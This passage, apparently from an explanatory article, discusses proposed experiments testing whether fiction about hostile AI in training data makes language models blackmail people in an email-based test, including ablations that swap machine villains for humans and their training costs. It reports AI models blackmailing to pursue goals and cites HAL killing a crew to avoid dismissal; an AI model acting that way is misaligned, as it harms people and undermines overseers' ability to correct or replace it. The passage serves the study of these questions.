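They would replace the missing text with neutral writing of the same length and give every model the same later training. They would then run the email test with and without an assigned goal. If only the first model blackmailed less, hostile fiction would be the likely source. If all three blackmailed as often as before, but only when they had a goal, pursuit of the goal would be a better explanation.

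Another version could keep the plots but replace the machines with humans. HAL would become a human steward who kills the crew after learning that they plan to dismiss him. If a model trained on these stories blackmailed as often as one trained on the originals, it would be learning from the plot, whether or not the villain was a machine.

Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, but they say models of that size aren't capable enough for tests like the email one. Larger models would cost far more. A reader of *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* suggested running a cheaper test by training a finished model a little further on short stories about misaligned AI. Someone who replied preferred to scatter such stories through the original training data, which is closer to how such text normally enters a model's training.

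Even the full experiment would provide little evidence about the individual influence of Shelley, Čapek or Asimov. Removing their books would leave many reviews, summaries and school essays that retell the plots, so a fair test of *Frankenstein* would have to remove its retellings too.
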